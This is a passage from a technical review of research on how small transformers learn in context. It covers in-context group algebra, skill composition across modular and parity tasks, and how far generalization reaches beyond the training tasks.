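In long prompts, the network can answer most queries by copying from earlier facts, because a ten-element group has only 100 facts. It can copy the answer to about 45% of queries after 50 facts and about 90% after 200. Todd and colleagues therefore also tested the network on prompts whose facts included neither the query xy nor its reverse, yx.

Accuracy on these queries was still nearly perfect, given enough facts. The network needed only a few facts for small groups such as C₄ but about 200 for D₅. During training, accuracy on these queries stayed low at first, while the network relied mainly on copying, and then rose abruptly. This resembles grokking, but the network had no fixed training set to memorize, since every prompt was newly generated.

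The network also solved problems from groups it had never trained on. Training included two of the five groups with eight elements, C₈ and D₄. On the other three, accuracy was about as high as on the training groups, even when copying was impossible. This is evidence against the explanation that the network stores the 11 training groups and matches each prompt to one of them.

Todd and colleagues also trained five networks on prompts that mixed groups to different degrees. Networks trained on more mixing tended to generalize sooner and reach higher accuracy on the held-out queries, although their training loss was higher. The network that saw only one group per prompt was the slowest to generalize. One likely reason is that facts repeat more often when a prompt has fewer groups, so copying works more often and there is less pressure to learn anything else.

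### Five possible rules

Todd and colleagues proposed five rules that could produce the right answers. The examples in the table use the letters from the first prompt above.

| Rule | Facts in the prompt | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | dm=b | dm | b |
| **Commutative copying** | dm=b | md | b |
| **Identity recognition** | kb=b | kf | f |
| **Cancellation by closure** | mk=m, md=b, mm=f, bb=d | mb | k |
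| **Associativity** | mm=f, md=b, mb=k | fd | k |

Commutative copying is always right in cyclic groups but often wrong in dihedral ones. Identity recognition works because kb=b implies that k is the identity, so kf must be f.

Cancellation finds the answer by elimination. For mb, the candidates are the letters that have appeared in facts with m or b, since these belong to the same group. This set, called the *closure*, is m, b, d, f and k. In a group, m gives a different result with each element, so mk=m, md=b and mm=f rule out m, b and f. No two elements give the same result when combined with b on the right, so bb=d rules out d. Only k is left, so mb=k.

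Associativity chains facts together. Since f is mm, the query fd equals (mm)d, which is m(md), or mb, and the last fact gives k.

Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each rule to measure how many queries it could solve. They ran the programs in the order of the table on 2,000 prompts of each kind, giving each program only the queries that the earlier ones had left unsolved. The figures below are areas under the curve, which average over prompt lengths.

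| Rule | Ordinary prompts | Prompts where copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | 67.9% | – |
| **Commutative copying** | 12.1% | – |
| **Identity recognition** | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| **Cancellation by closure** | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| **Associativity** | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| **All rules together** | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| **The network's accuracy** | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The network did slightly better than all the rules combined. Where copying was impossible, the gap was mainly in short prompts. Lucky guesses may explain part of this gap, because the facts can narrow the answer to two or three letters without determining it.

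### Which rules does the network follow?

Coverage shows which queries a rule could solve, and a network may solve them in some other way. Todd and colleagues therefore built a test set for each rule, leaving out duplicate and reversed facts where these would give the answer away. These are the main network's scores:

| Test set | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
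| **Copying** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Commutative copying** | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| **Identity recognition** | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| **Cancellation by closure** | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| **Associativity** | 65% | 60% | 57% | 40% |

Todd and colleagues interpret the roughly 60% score on associativity as partial learning. This may overstate what the network learned, because elimination can produce some correct answers on this set. In the example above, md=b rules out b as the answer to fd. It also rules out f, because fd=f would make d the identity, and then md would be m. That leaves three of the five letters, and further facts would narrow the choice more. A network that had learned to chain facts should also not get worse as the prompt grows.

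Identity recognition and cancellation cover only 67.8% of the queries that copying can't solve, but the network answered 87.3% of those queries correctly. It must therefore have solved at least 60% of the queries that the two methods don't cover, through associativity, partial elimination or another method.

Todd and colleagues compared nine networks with vectors of at least 512 numbers and different numbers of layers and heads. All nine answered at least 93% of the held-out queries correctly, but their scores on associativity ranged from 52% to 88%. One of them had the same architecture as the main network and scored 86% on associativity. High overall accuracy therefore seems to require little skill at associativity.

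### Structures that are not groups

Structures that share only some properties of groups offer another test of the rules. A *semigroup* has an associative operation but need not have an identity or inverses. In a *quasigroup*, every element appears exactly once in each row and column of the table, so cancellation works, but associativity can fail. A *magma* has an operation with no required properties.

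When copying was impossible, the network did well on the semigroup, reached at most 50% on the quasigroup, and scored near zero on the magma. Nothing in a magma's definition connects a missing answer to the other facts, so the near-zero score isn't a failure of the network.

The semigroup result is surprising because associativity is the only rule a semigroup guarantees, and it is the rule the network handles worst. One possible explanation is that some semigroups have very repetitive tables. For example, if every combination gives the same letter, the operation is associative, and a network can answer by repeating that letter. Todd and colleagues do not say which semigroups they used.

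On the quasigroup prompts where cancellation leaves a single answer, accuracy reached 100% at around 50 facts. Todd and colleagues conclude that the network's cancellation method does not depend on the particular structure, as long as the cancellation law holds. Their conclusion does not explain the overall score of 50%. If the quasigroups had eight elements, like the unseen groups, 200 random facts would leave a single answer for about 99% of the held-out queries. The network would then fail on many queries that cancellation could solve.

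Results on the cancellation test set suggest the same, since accuracy fell from 97% with 50 facts to 76% with 200. Yet on ordinary group prompts of 200 facts, the network is nearly always right. Either the cancellation prompts are unusual, or the network handles long prompts with another method that Todd and colleagues have not identified.

### Activation patching and the copying head

To find the parts of the network that carry out each rule, Todd and colleagues used *activation patching*, here on single attention heads. They recorded a head's output at the query's equals sign in a prompt where copying gives the answer, and inserted it at the same place in a second prompt where copying doesn't. The head's effect is

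P(answer to the first prompt | second prompt with the head replaced) − P(answer to the first prompt | second prompt)

An effect near 1 means that this head alone carries enough information to make the network give the first prompt's answer, while an effect near 0 means that replacing the head makes little or no difference.

Averaged over 200 prompts, one head in the last layer had an effect of 0.91, and no other head exceeded 0.08. It was also the only head with a strong effect on commutative copying, at 0.48. When the query has appeared before, the head attends to the earlier answer and raises that letter's score. If only the reversed fact is available, it attends to that instead.

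The head copies even when copying gives the wrong answer. On prompts with a reversed fact, the letter it promoted most was correct 97% of the time in cyclic groups but only 32.5% of the time in dihedral groups. In the dihedral groups, that letter was still the one it attended to most 97% of the time. When Todd and colleagues added a false duplicate of a fact to the prompt, the head promoted both the true and the false answer. Other parts of the network must therefore correct its mistakes.

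### How the network recognizes the identity and cancels

Two heads in the last layer work together when the query contains the identity. One raises the scores of both letters in the query. The other is the copying head, which here attends to earlier facts that reveal the identity and lowers that letter's score. For the query kf, where k is the identity, the first head raises the scores of k and f, the copying head lowers the score of k, and the model predicts f.

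Todd and colleagues tested this account by manipulating the network. The leading principal component of the last attention layer's output separates queries that contain an identity from those that don't. When they shifted the output vectors of 5,000 queries without an identity along this direction, the network answered with one of the query's own letters 99.2% of the time. When they also added a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity, the network chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. With a false fact that made the right letter look like the identity, it chose the left letter 79.6% of the time.

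Several heads carry out cancellation. One attends mostly to the answers of facts that have the same left letter as the query, and another to the answers of facts with the same right letter. Both lower the scores of these letters. To test the closure and the eliminated letters separately, Todd and colleagues searched for a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that represents the closure. They transferred this part from one prompt to another, so the closure came from the first and the eliminated letters from the second. In 99.8% of cases, the network then gave the answer that this combination implies. A similar search found a part that represents the eliminated letters.

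The second experiment is weaker evidence than the patching of single heads, because the researchers trained the 16 dimensions to produce the predicted answers. But the search for the closure succeeded fully only in the last attention layer, and neither part could replace the other. The causal evidence for these rules is stronger than the evidence for the circles in the modular networks.

The skills appeared in the same order across training runs. The networks first learned where the equals signs and commas go, then which letters belong together. Next they learned to copy exact facts, and then reversed ones. After that, identity recognition and cancellation improved together, and the networks had some success on associativity last. Todd and colleagues suggest that identity recognition and cancellation develop together because both depend on lowering the scores of certain letters.

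### Do the changing symbols explain the missing circles?

Todd and colleagues conclude that their networks reason with relations between symbols instead of the geometric number codes that researchers have found in networks trained on symbols with fixed meanings. The lack of such codes in the embeddings follows almost directly from the design, since no fixed position can encode the value of a letter whose meaning changes. But a network could still arrange the letters on a circle in its later layers, once the facts determine which letter plays which role. They do not report a test for this.

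There is also a theoretical reason to expect relational rules. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed tasks that stay the same when the tokens are consistently relabelled. They proved that a transformer made only of attention layers can stay within a small set of weight patterns throughout training if it starts there. When tokens have no fixed associations, a network in this set can compare two tokens only by whether they are the same. The evidence that other networks move towards the set is experimental. Musat and colleagues do not discuss the algebra task, but it seems to fit the theory because its letters are interchangeable, except for one that Todd and colleagues never used as the identity in training.

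The two tasks differ in more than their symbols, however:

| | Modular functions | In-context algebra |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbols** | fixed numbers | letters reassigned in every prompt |
| **Possible answers** | 29 | 3 to 10 in each group |
| **Examples per prompt** | 32, from a table of 841 | 200, from tables of at most 100 |
| **Operation** | ax + by, with hidden a and b | the operation of a group |
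| **Training target** | only the answers | every token |

Several of these differences favour relational rules. In a ten-element group, 200 facts include about 20 with the query's left letter and 20 with its right letter, which is plenty for ruling out answers by cancellation. In a modular prompt with 31 examples, only about one example shares the query's x and about one shares its y, so cancellation would rule out about two of the 29 answers. Commutative copying is valid for only the 29 modular tasks with a = b, and only the task (1, 1) has an identity element. These rules would therefore be of little use in the modular task, whether or not its symbols had fixed meanings. Training to predict every token also rewards a network for learning which letters belong together, since the letters in a query come from the same group.

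Fixed symbols do not guarantee circular representations either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether these representations emerge. When each number was a single token, as in the modular task, several strategies were possible and the representations varied with the optimizer.

A cleaner comparison would keep the algebra task unchanged but give each element the same letter in every prompt. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) came close to this with a different task in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. In their task, a network learns that A ranks above B and B above C, and must infer that A ranks above C. They pretrained transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how often each ordering appeared. When a few orderings dominated, the networks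 did well on familiar items without help from the prompt. When all the orderings were about equally common, the networks did better at working out new orderings from the prompt. The networks did well at both when the frequencies were between these extremes.

Russin and colleagues also showed that the two abilities depend on different parts of a network. Erasing the vector direction that encoded an item's rank hurt the network's answers about familiar items but left its reasoning from the prompt largely intact. Disabling two attention heads that read the prompt had the opposite effect. This supports the idea that consistent meanings encourage stored geometry and changing meanings encourage reasoning from the prompt. The comparison with the algebra networks is imperfect, because Russin's networks stored an ordering along a line and wrote out intermediate steps before answering about new items,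 whereas the algebra networks answer in one pass.

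## Can models compose operations they have learned separately?

He et al. write that their network solves new tasks "by combining the solved tasks". The phrase could refer to examples in the prompt, operations such as multiplication and addition, or whole tasks from training, and the evidence for each reading is very different.

### What do the modular networks combine?

The four-layer network combines examples, as its answers to the full grid of queries showed, but this is a weak form of composition. Least squares also adds up weighted examples, and statisticians don't call that composing skills. The examples in a prompt all come from one task, so the network is combining data rather than abilities it learned at different times.

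Combining operations is closer to what people usually mean by skill composition. Any network that answers correctly has to multiply and add in some form, so correct answers alone don't show that it contains a multiplier and an adder that work independently. The best sign that the two are separate is that two-layer networks learned to rescale examples but mostly could not add them. However, He and colleagues did not train or test either operation by itself.

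The family includes the tasks needed for such an experiment. In 57 of the 841 tasks, at least one coefficient is zero, so no addition is needed. For example, (5, 0) only requires multiplying x by 5. The task (1, 1) only requires addition. A network that trained on these 58 tasks and then solved tasks like (6, 6) would have combined the two operations without practicing the combination. A failure would be hard to interpret at p = 29, because these networks needed about 256 training tasks even when most of them involved both operations.

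In the most literal sense, composing operations means building new tasks from stored ones. This is possible in principle because the sum of two modular linear functions is another modular linear function. For example, the task (6, 6) is the sum of (2, 5) and (4, 1). For the input pair (5, 4), those two tasks give 1 and 24, which add up to 25, the right answer for (6, 6). Weighted sums of any two tasks that are not multiples of each other can produce all 841 tasks.

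None of the experiments supports the idea that networks solve unseen tasks by combining stored ones, and one result counts against it. If networks did this, better storage should help them with unseen tasks, but the six-layer networks with 256 training tasks lost the ability to solve unseen tasks as they came to rely on memorization. This evidence is indirect, because a network might store tasks in a form that it can't add together.

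### Showing the parts before the whole

Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, used a function that has two parts by construction:

z = b^(a^x) mod 59

The inner part raises a to the power x, and the outer part raises b to the power of the result. As before, a and b are hidden. Both are primitive roots of 59, so their powers produce every non-zero remainder modulo 59, as the powers of 27 do modulo 29. There are 28 such roots, which gives 784 pairs (a, b). Lee and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and tested on the rest. Every a and every b occurred in training, so only the combinations in the test were new.

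In *curriculum* prompts, examples of both parts came before examples of the composite function. The table shows an illustrative prompt with 10, 10 and 4 examples for a = 2 and b = 10.

| Part of the prompt | Function | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| **First 10 examples** | 2^x mod 59 | 3 → 8, 6 → 5 |
| **Next 10 examples** | 10^x mod 59 | 3 → 56, 5 → 54 |
| **Last 4 examples** | 10^(2^x) mod 59 | 3 → 15, 6 → 9 |

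The comparison networks trained on prompts with 24 examples of the composite function and on separate prompts containing the single exponentials. Both groups therefore trained on the same kinds of examples with the same weight, and differed only in whether the single exponentials and the composite function appeared in the same prompt.

Both kinds of network reached high accuracy on unseen pairs, so success on unseen modular tasks does not prove that a network composes the parts.

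The curriculum networks made far fewer errors than the other networks on the first composite query, before they had seen any composite examples. This comparison alone is uneven, because the other networks had no information at that point. However, the curriculum networks also made fewer errors at the end of the prompt, when the other networks had seen 20 or more composite examples and their errors had levelled off. Every curriculum helped with a modulus of 37, but only the one with 11 examples of each part helped with 41, because networks that got fewer examples did not learn the single exponentials.

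### Do the networks compute the intermediate values?

Lee and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal vectors, to look for b and the exponent a^x inside the networks as they processed the composite examples. In the network trained with 10, 10 and 4 examples, the probes recovered both values well, and best from layers five and six of eight, before the final answer. They did much worse on the networks trained without a curriculum. When the researchers shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy fell to almost zero.

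The result for the exponent is more informative than it first appears, because applying one displayed function to the output of the other can give the wrong answer. For x = 6 in the table, the first function gives 5 and the second turns 5 into 54, but the right answer is 9. The powers of 10 modulo 59 repeat every 58 steps, so the exponent 2⁶ = 64 has to be reduced modulo 58. This gives 6, and 10⁶ modulo 59 is 9. The first function reduces the exponent modulo 59 instead. The two remainders agree while a^x is below 58 and rarely after that.

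The probes tested for the remainder modulo 58, which the examples of the first function do not supply, so a network that contains this value must compute it by a method it learned in training. The network seems to infer a and b from the curriculum examples, and it then uses them in a calculation that the examples do not demonstrate.

The poor results for the other networks are harder to interpret, because a network can solve the composite task without b. Suppose it has inferred that a = 2 and is given the composite example 3 → 15. Moving from x = 3 to x = 6 multiplies the exponent by 2³ = 8, so the new answer is 15⁸ ≡ 9 (mod 59). This is like ratio matching, but with an earlier answer raised to a power instead of multiplied. A probe that fails to find b therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the structure of the problem.

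Probes also give only correlational evidence, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. In a second test, which came closer to showing cause and effect, they gave curriculum networks examples of the parts for one pair (a, b), followed by composite examples for a different pair. Networks trained with 10, 10 and 4 examples, or with eight of each, failed on the composites and did not improve with more composite examples, so they must have relied on the parts.

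Networks trained with 4, 4 and 16 examples improved slightly in the same test, so they had also learned to use the composite examples directly. Probes found the intermediate values in these networks at the first composite query, where the parts are the only source of information, but much less clearly afterwards. The 4-4-16 network learned to solve composites from examples before it learned the single exponentials, whereas the 10-10-4 network solved composites only after learning the single exponentials. The balance of examples in the training prompts affected how much a network relied on composition, and intermediate cases were common.

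Examples of the separate operations can also hurt a model's performance if training has not taught it how to use them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pretrained language models on nine tasks, each combining two simple ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap them". The prompts contained examples of each operation alone and of both together, in random order.

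Accuracy rose with more examples of the combined task but fell with more examples of the simple tasks. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and did so more often when given more examples of it. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote the simple examples in the format of the combined task, with symbols in place of the missing steps. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may do better.

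### One adder for two kinds of input

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 59 when one or both could be replaced by a variable. A prompt might contain the assignments c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, followed by the query b + 19, whose answer is 36. To answer, the network has to find the value of b and then add.

They removed about 30% of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from the training additions. If they removed 1 + 3, for instance, the network never trained on it in any form, including c = 1 followed by c + 3. They also barred some variables from being the first number in a sum and others from being the second, though their descriptions disagree about which position b was barred from. The trained network scored 99.4% on the missing pairs and 99.6% on the missing variable positions.

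The network has two layers with one attention head each, and a single MLP at the end. Exoo and colleagues traced its method in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number takes on the name of its variable, and the final equals sign takes on the names of the variables in the sum.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose names match, or directly to any numbers written in the sum.
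3. The MLP adds the two numbers.

If this is right, the network should use the same adder for 17 + 19 and for b + 19 when b = 17. The vectors entering the MLP were indeed nearly parallel for prompts that required the same sum, whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. Exoo and colleagues then isolated the path through the MLP and fed it pairs of numbers without the rest of the network. It gave the right sum for all but two of the 3,481 pairs (99.94%). The MLP uses sines and cosines like those in networks that learn only modular addition.

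The modular networks lack this kind of test. An experimenter can run the adder alone, measure how well it works, and show that the network uses it in both settings. The detailed analysis covers one training run, although a second run had a similar learning curve.

### How the parts came together in training

The network learned in three phases. In about the first 5,000 steps, it learned to add numbers that appeared directly in the sum. Accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400 because the second layer began to match variable names. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000, the network learned to handle variables in positions where they had never appeared during training.

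In the last phase, the network could already look up variables and add numbers, but for about 9,000 steps it failed when b was the second number in the sum because the equals sign attended too weakly to b in that position. In the second run, the same delay affected k on the left of the sum.

The network also needed some training examples of the combination itself. After 30,000 steps, it could solve all sums of two variables only if training had included at least about one such sum for every five sums without variables. For it to add unseen pairs of numbers, training had to include at least a quarter of all pairs.

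Exoo and colleagues offer a theoretical account of why the lookup develops after the adder. They analyse a simplified network in which the first layer and the adder already work, and the equals sign attends mainly to the number in the sum. Each training prompt assigns a number n to a variable v and asks for v + m. They prove that one step of gradient descent changes the second layer's attention matrix mainly by adding

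Σᵥ (Φeᵥ)(Φeᵥ + p)ᵀ

where eᵥ is the embedding of variable v, Φeᵥ is the form in which the first layer passes it on, and p marks the position of the equals sign. This term raises the attention from the equals sign to an assigned number when both carry the same variable name.

The adder supplies the training signal. When it receives both n and m, the score of the right answer, n + m, goes up, so the loss falls if the equals sign attends more to n. The other contributions average to zero or nearly zero over random numbers. A network without a working adder would not get this signal, which fits the order in which the trained network learned its parts.

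However, the theorem's conditions don't match the experiment. The leftover terms are of order V(1/N + 1/T), for V variables, N numbers and T positions, plus a part that is small when the network's initial scores are small. They are negligible only if N and T are much larger than V. In the experiment, V = 12, N = 59 and T = 16, so V(1/N + 1/T) is about 0.95, roughly the size of the main term. The theorem therefore describes a plausible way for the parts to connect, but doesn't show that the trained network connects them that way.

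### Few training tasks and millions of combinations

If a network can reuse the operations it has learned, it should need far fewer training tasks than there are combinations of operations. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formalized this in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* for tasks with T steps and D possible operations at each step, which gives Dᵀ possible tasks. Every example shows the result of each step, not just the final answer, a format known as *chain of thought*.

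Their theorem guarantees that a suitable learning method exists. It trains on n tasks chosen at random, with

n ≥ D ln(100DT)

and then receives at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² examples of an unseen task. The number c, between 0 and 1, measures how different two tasks look, at a minimum, when they differ in one step. If the method has unlimited examples of each training task, it identifies every step of the unseen task with a probability of at least 98%.

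The proof is mostly a counting argument. If every operation occurs at every step somewhere in the training tasks, the method can learn all DT combinations of operation and step, then work out a new task one step at a time. A random task lacks a given operation at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D. The chance that n tasks miss any combination is therefore at most DT e^(−n/D), which is 1% when n = D ln(100DT). Errors in identifying the new task add at most another 1% to the chance of failure.

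The method in the proof treats the steps as separate from the start. A transformer has to learn to separate them, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will, so Abedsoltan and colleagues tested whether one does. In their arithmetic test, each task is a sequence of plus and times signs, applied from left to right to inputs of 0 or 1. For the signs +, ×, + and the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the written steps are 2, 0 and 1. With 25 signs there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, tasks. A transformer trained on a few hundred of them generalized to the others.

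The theorem's formula gives 18 tasks for this case, so the transformer needed perhaps ten times as many as the ideal method. Fewer than 18 would be enough if the tasks were chosen carefully, because two tasks, one with only plus signs and one with only times signs, together contain every operation at every step.

Written steps make the operations easy to identify, because whenever the next input is 1, adding raises the running result by one and multiplying leaves it unchanged. Each example therefore reveals at least half of the operations on average, and 40 examples in the prompt are more than enough to reveal all of them. This largely removes the difficult part of in-context learning, which is working out the hidden rule from its final results.

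Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd or even. With 15 inputs and seven hidden positions, training on 122 of the 6,435 possible tasks was enough for over 95% accuracy on unseen ones. In a smaller version with ten inputs and two hidden positions, networks trained only on the final answers did little better than guessing, regardless of the number of training tasks.

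That failure may have a cause other than composition, because without the written steps the networks also struggled with new inputs for tasks they had trained on. The networks were small, with three layers of one attention head each, and the parity experiments with up to 15 inputs used only 20,000 training examples. He and colleagues trained their networks on about 205 million prompts, and those networks solved unseen tasks without written steps.

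We can also apply the formula to a step-by-step version of the modular task, in which a network writes down ax and then ax + by. With 29 choices at each of two steps, n would be 29 ln 5,800, or about 252. This is close to 256, the number of tasks that the modular networks needed, but the match is a coincidence. Allowing a 10% chance of a gap in the training tasks instead of 1% would give about 185.

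### What did training leave out?

The studies differ in how much they kept back for testing and in what they count as success.

| Study | Kept out of training | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | about 70% of the pairs (a, b), with 256 training tasks | at least 75% of final answers correct |
| Lee and colleagues | 20% of the pairs (a, b) | fewer errors than networks without a curriculum |
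| Exoo and colleagues | about 30% of number pairs, and some variable positions | accuracy on each, about 99% |
| Abedsoltan and colleagues | all but a few hundred of 33.6 million sign sequences | accuracy on unseen tasks, with written steps |

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) holds out much less. The researchers trained a small transformer on chains of two operations, each drawn from a set of seven, and excluded one of the 49 possible pairs at a time. The network had to name both operations and write down the intermediate and final results. Changing selected inputs altered its choice of operations in a way that showed which inputs it used to identify each one. The test is therefore informative about how the network solves the problem, even though only 2% of the pairs are new.

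In all these experiments, the networks had already been trained on the parts, as the theorem requires. Abedsoltan and colleagues showed what happens when a part is missing from training. They used parity tasks with three hidden positions among ten inputs. When they removed every training task that had position 5 as its second hidden position, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. When they removed the tasks that contained both positions 4 and 6, accuracy on those tasks was 96.2%, because the network had seen each of the two positions in other combinations.

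The networks had also been trained on composed tasks. The curriculum prompts ended with composite examples, Exoo and colleagues included sums with variables throughout training, and every arithmetic task was a complete chain. The experiments therefore show that networks can handle new combinations of parts within a familiar structure. None of them trained a network only on the separate parts and then tested whether it could combine them.

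This matters because networks do not always learn component skills in the order a person would. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on arithmetic failed to compose skills, and traces the failure to how they acquire skills during training. It proposes curricula that teach the component skills before requiring their composition, but leaves open whether these would make composition more robust.

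## How far beyond the training tasks does the generalization reach?

The unseen tasks that He and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" come from the same 29-by-29 grid as the training tasks. How far the networks generalize depends on what an unseen task contains that the training tasks did not.

### What is new in an unseen task

Each rectangle of training tasks uses two different values of a and two of b. A rectangle placed at random leaves out a given value of a, such as 6, with probability 27/29. A training set of 256 tasks contains 64 rectangles. If they are placed independently, the probability that all of them leave out a = 6 is (27/29)⁶⁴, or about 1%. This calculation ignores overlaps between rectangles. The table repeats it for other numbers of tasks.

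| Training tasks | Chance that a given value of a is missing | Unseen tasks whose a and b both occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87% | 1% |
| 64 | 32% | 42% |
| 128 | 10% | 77% |
| 256 | 1% | 97% |
| 512 | 0.01% | over 99.9% |

With 256 training tasks, each value of a occurs in about nine of them on average. An unseen task such as (6, 6) therefore nearly always combines two coefficients that appeared in training, and only their pairing is new.

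However, familiar coefficients do not explain the threshold. Networks trained on 128 tasks could not solve unseen ones, even though about three-quarters of the unseen tasks had both a familiar a and a familiar b.

The values of the coefficients may not matter much for these networks. Suppose we removed all 29 tasks with a = 20 from training. The example (1, 2) → 18 fits one task for each value of a, so it would still occur under the other 28 values. Only 28 of the 24,361 possible examples would disappear, those with y = 0, nonzero x and z = 20x. The main change would be in which examples occur together, since two independent examples determine the task.

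Removing every task with a particular value of a from training would test both how far the generalization reaches and which method the network uses. A network that uses modular regression should cope well, because the regression weights depend only on the input pairs, but one that first works out a and then multiplies x by it would have to handle an intermediate value it had never needed in training.

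### What a harder test would hold out

Tianyu He and colleagues did not exclude any coefficient value entirely from training. Other transformers have handled number sequences with unseen multipliers, increments and moduli, and algebra problems from unseen groups, but they were trained on different problems from the ones He and colleagues used.

The parity experiment of Abedsoltan and colleagues comes closer. Their networks succeeded when training omitted a pair of hidden positions, but failed when 5 had never been the second position, even though it still occurred as the first or third. The modular experiments resemble the easier of these two tests because they mostly hold out pairings. The comparison is limited because the parity networks wrote out intermediate steps and had to use the second hidden position to produce the second step, whereas a modular network never has to produce the coefficient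 *a*.

A third variable would be a bigger change. The function would become z = ax + by + cw, with 24,389 possible tasks, and a network would need three independent examples instead of two. If c were zero in every training task, using w would not lower the training loss. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports that Hill and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in linear regression. The transformers failed on test tasks whose coefficient vectors were at right angles to those in training.

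A non-linear term would make modular regression itself give wrong answers. For example, the function z = 6x + 6y + xy mod 29 gives the examples (1, 2) → 20 and (3, 1) → 27. The query (4, 3) is the sum of the two input pairs, so modular regression adds their outputs and gets 20 + 27 = 47 ≡ 18 (mod 29). The right answer is 24 + 18 + 12 = 54 ≡ 25 (mod 29). A network could still solve such tasks by treating xy as a third variable, but training on linear tasks would not teach it to compute xy.

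### Training on part of a sphere

In linear regression, researchers can hold out a whole region of tasks, as *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* does in its spherical-cap experiments. Each task there is a linear function of ten variables whose coefficient vector has length 1. A cap contains every vector within an angle φ of its centre, so φ = 90° gives half the sphere and 180° all of it.

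The researchers trained 12 ten-layer networks, with φ rising from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and gave each network 50 examples per prompt. They then measured each network's error on test tasks in narrow bands at increasing distances from the centre of the cap, up to nearly the opposite side of the sphere.

Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Above about 120°, the error was low and nearly the same in every band, including those outside the cap. The threshold stayed at about 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers, and in a problem with only three variables. But φ varied in steps of 15°, so a small shift would be hard to see. The threshold rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy or when the network had to classify inputs instead of predicting a number.

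A cap with an angular radius of 120° covers 75% of the sphere with three variables and about 94% with ten. With ten variables, the networks generalized to the remaining 6% of possible tasks, while the modular networks needed to train on only about 30% of the grid. But the 6% all lie in one region, where the farthest task is 60° from its nearest training task, while the unseen tasks in the modular grid are scattered among the training tasks.

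A predictor that matched the training distribution exactly would use only coefficient vectors inside the training cap. For the task on the far side, 60° away, its best choice would be a vector at the edge of the cap, and its average squared error would be 1, the same as if it always answered zero. The transformers did much better, so they cannot have fitted the training distribution perfectly. Their ability to generalize depended on this imperfect fit, much as a modular network can solve unseen tasks only if it does not rely entirely on lookup.

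Specializing in the training tasks also has benefits. For φ up to about 90°, the networks beat least squares on short prompts for tasks inside the cap, because they could rule out coefficient vectors outside it. Lookup has the same kind of advantage in the modular setting.

The threshold also depends on how the tasks are parameterized, so 120° is not a general constant. For small non-linear functions with 12 parameters, the threshold was about 60° when all the parameters came from one sphere and about 135° when they came from two separate spheres.

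### Larger coefficients

Modular arithmetic also removes a difficulty of ordinary arithmetic, where an unseen linear function can require outputs outside the range of the training data. Here that can't happen, because every coefficient and answer is a number from 0 to 28.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers on functions f(x) = ax + b. In the main experiments, a and b came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. When they tested the networks on coefficients drawn with larger standard deviations, errors rose quickly. For a network with 12 layers, the squared error was practically zero at a standard deviation of 2, about 1 at 4 and 74 at 10. At 10, averaging the answers of the three nearest examples gave an error of 4.

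Naim and colleagues found that the networks' predictions stayed within limits, often close to the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range of coefficients extended the limits but made the networks less precise. The researchers conclude that the networks do not perform linear regression, but the evidence shows only that the networks don't apply it to all numbers. A network could approximate regression well within the training range and fail outside it.

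The sphere experiments show a similar asymmetry. When the training cap was at least about 45° wide, networks trained on coefficient vectors of length 1 also solved tasks with shorter vectors. Shorter vectors produce smaller answers, so the networks did not have to go beyond the values they had seen.

### Other kinds of function

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, tested transfer between classes of functions. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 variables, one on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and one on functions computed by small neural networks, then tested each on all three classes.

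Each transformer did well on new functions from its own class. Given enough examples from another class, its errors came close to those of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. On quadratic data, for instance, the transformer trained on linear functions behaved as if it were fitting a linear function. Its error also peaked when the prompt had exactly 20 examples, as is typical of linear models with 20 coefficients.

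They then trained transformers on up to a million linear functions to test whether more training tasks would help. A million is at least 30 times the number at which Raventós and colleagues had found that regression transformers begin to solve new linear tasks. The additional tasks did not improve performance on the quadratic functions or the small neural networks.

The quadratic case is hard for a network that fits linear functions because the inputs are symmetric around zero, so each input is uncorrelated with every squared input. The best linear fit without a constant term to a quadratic function therefore predicts zero for every query. More linear training tasks could make a network better at finding this fit, but the fit doesn't help it predict a quadratic function.

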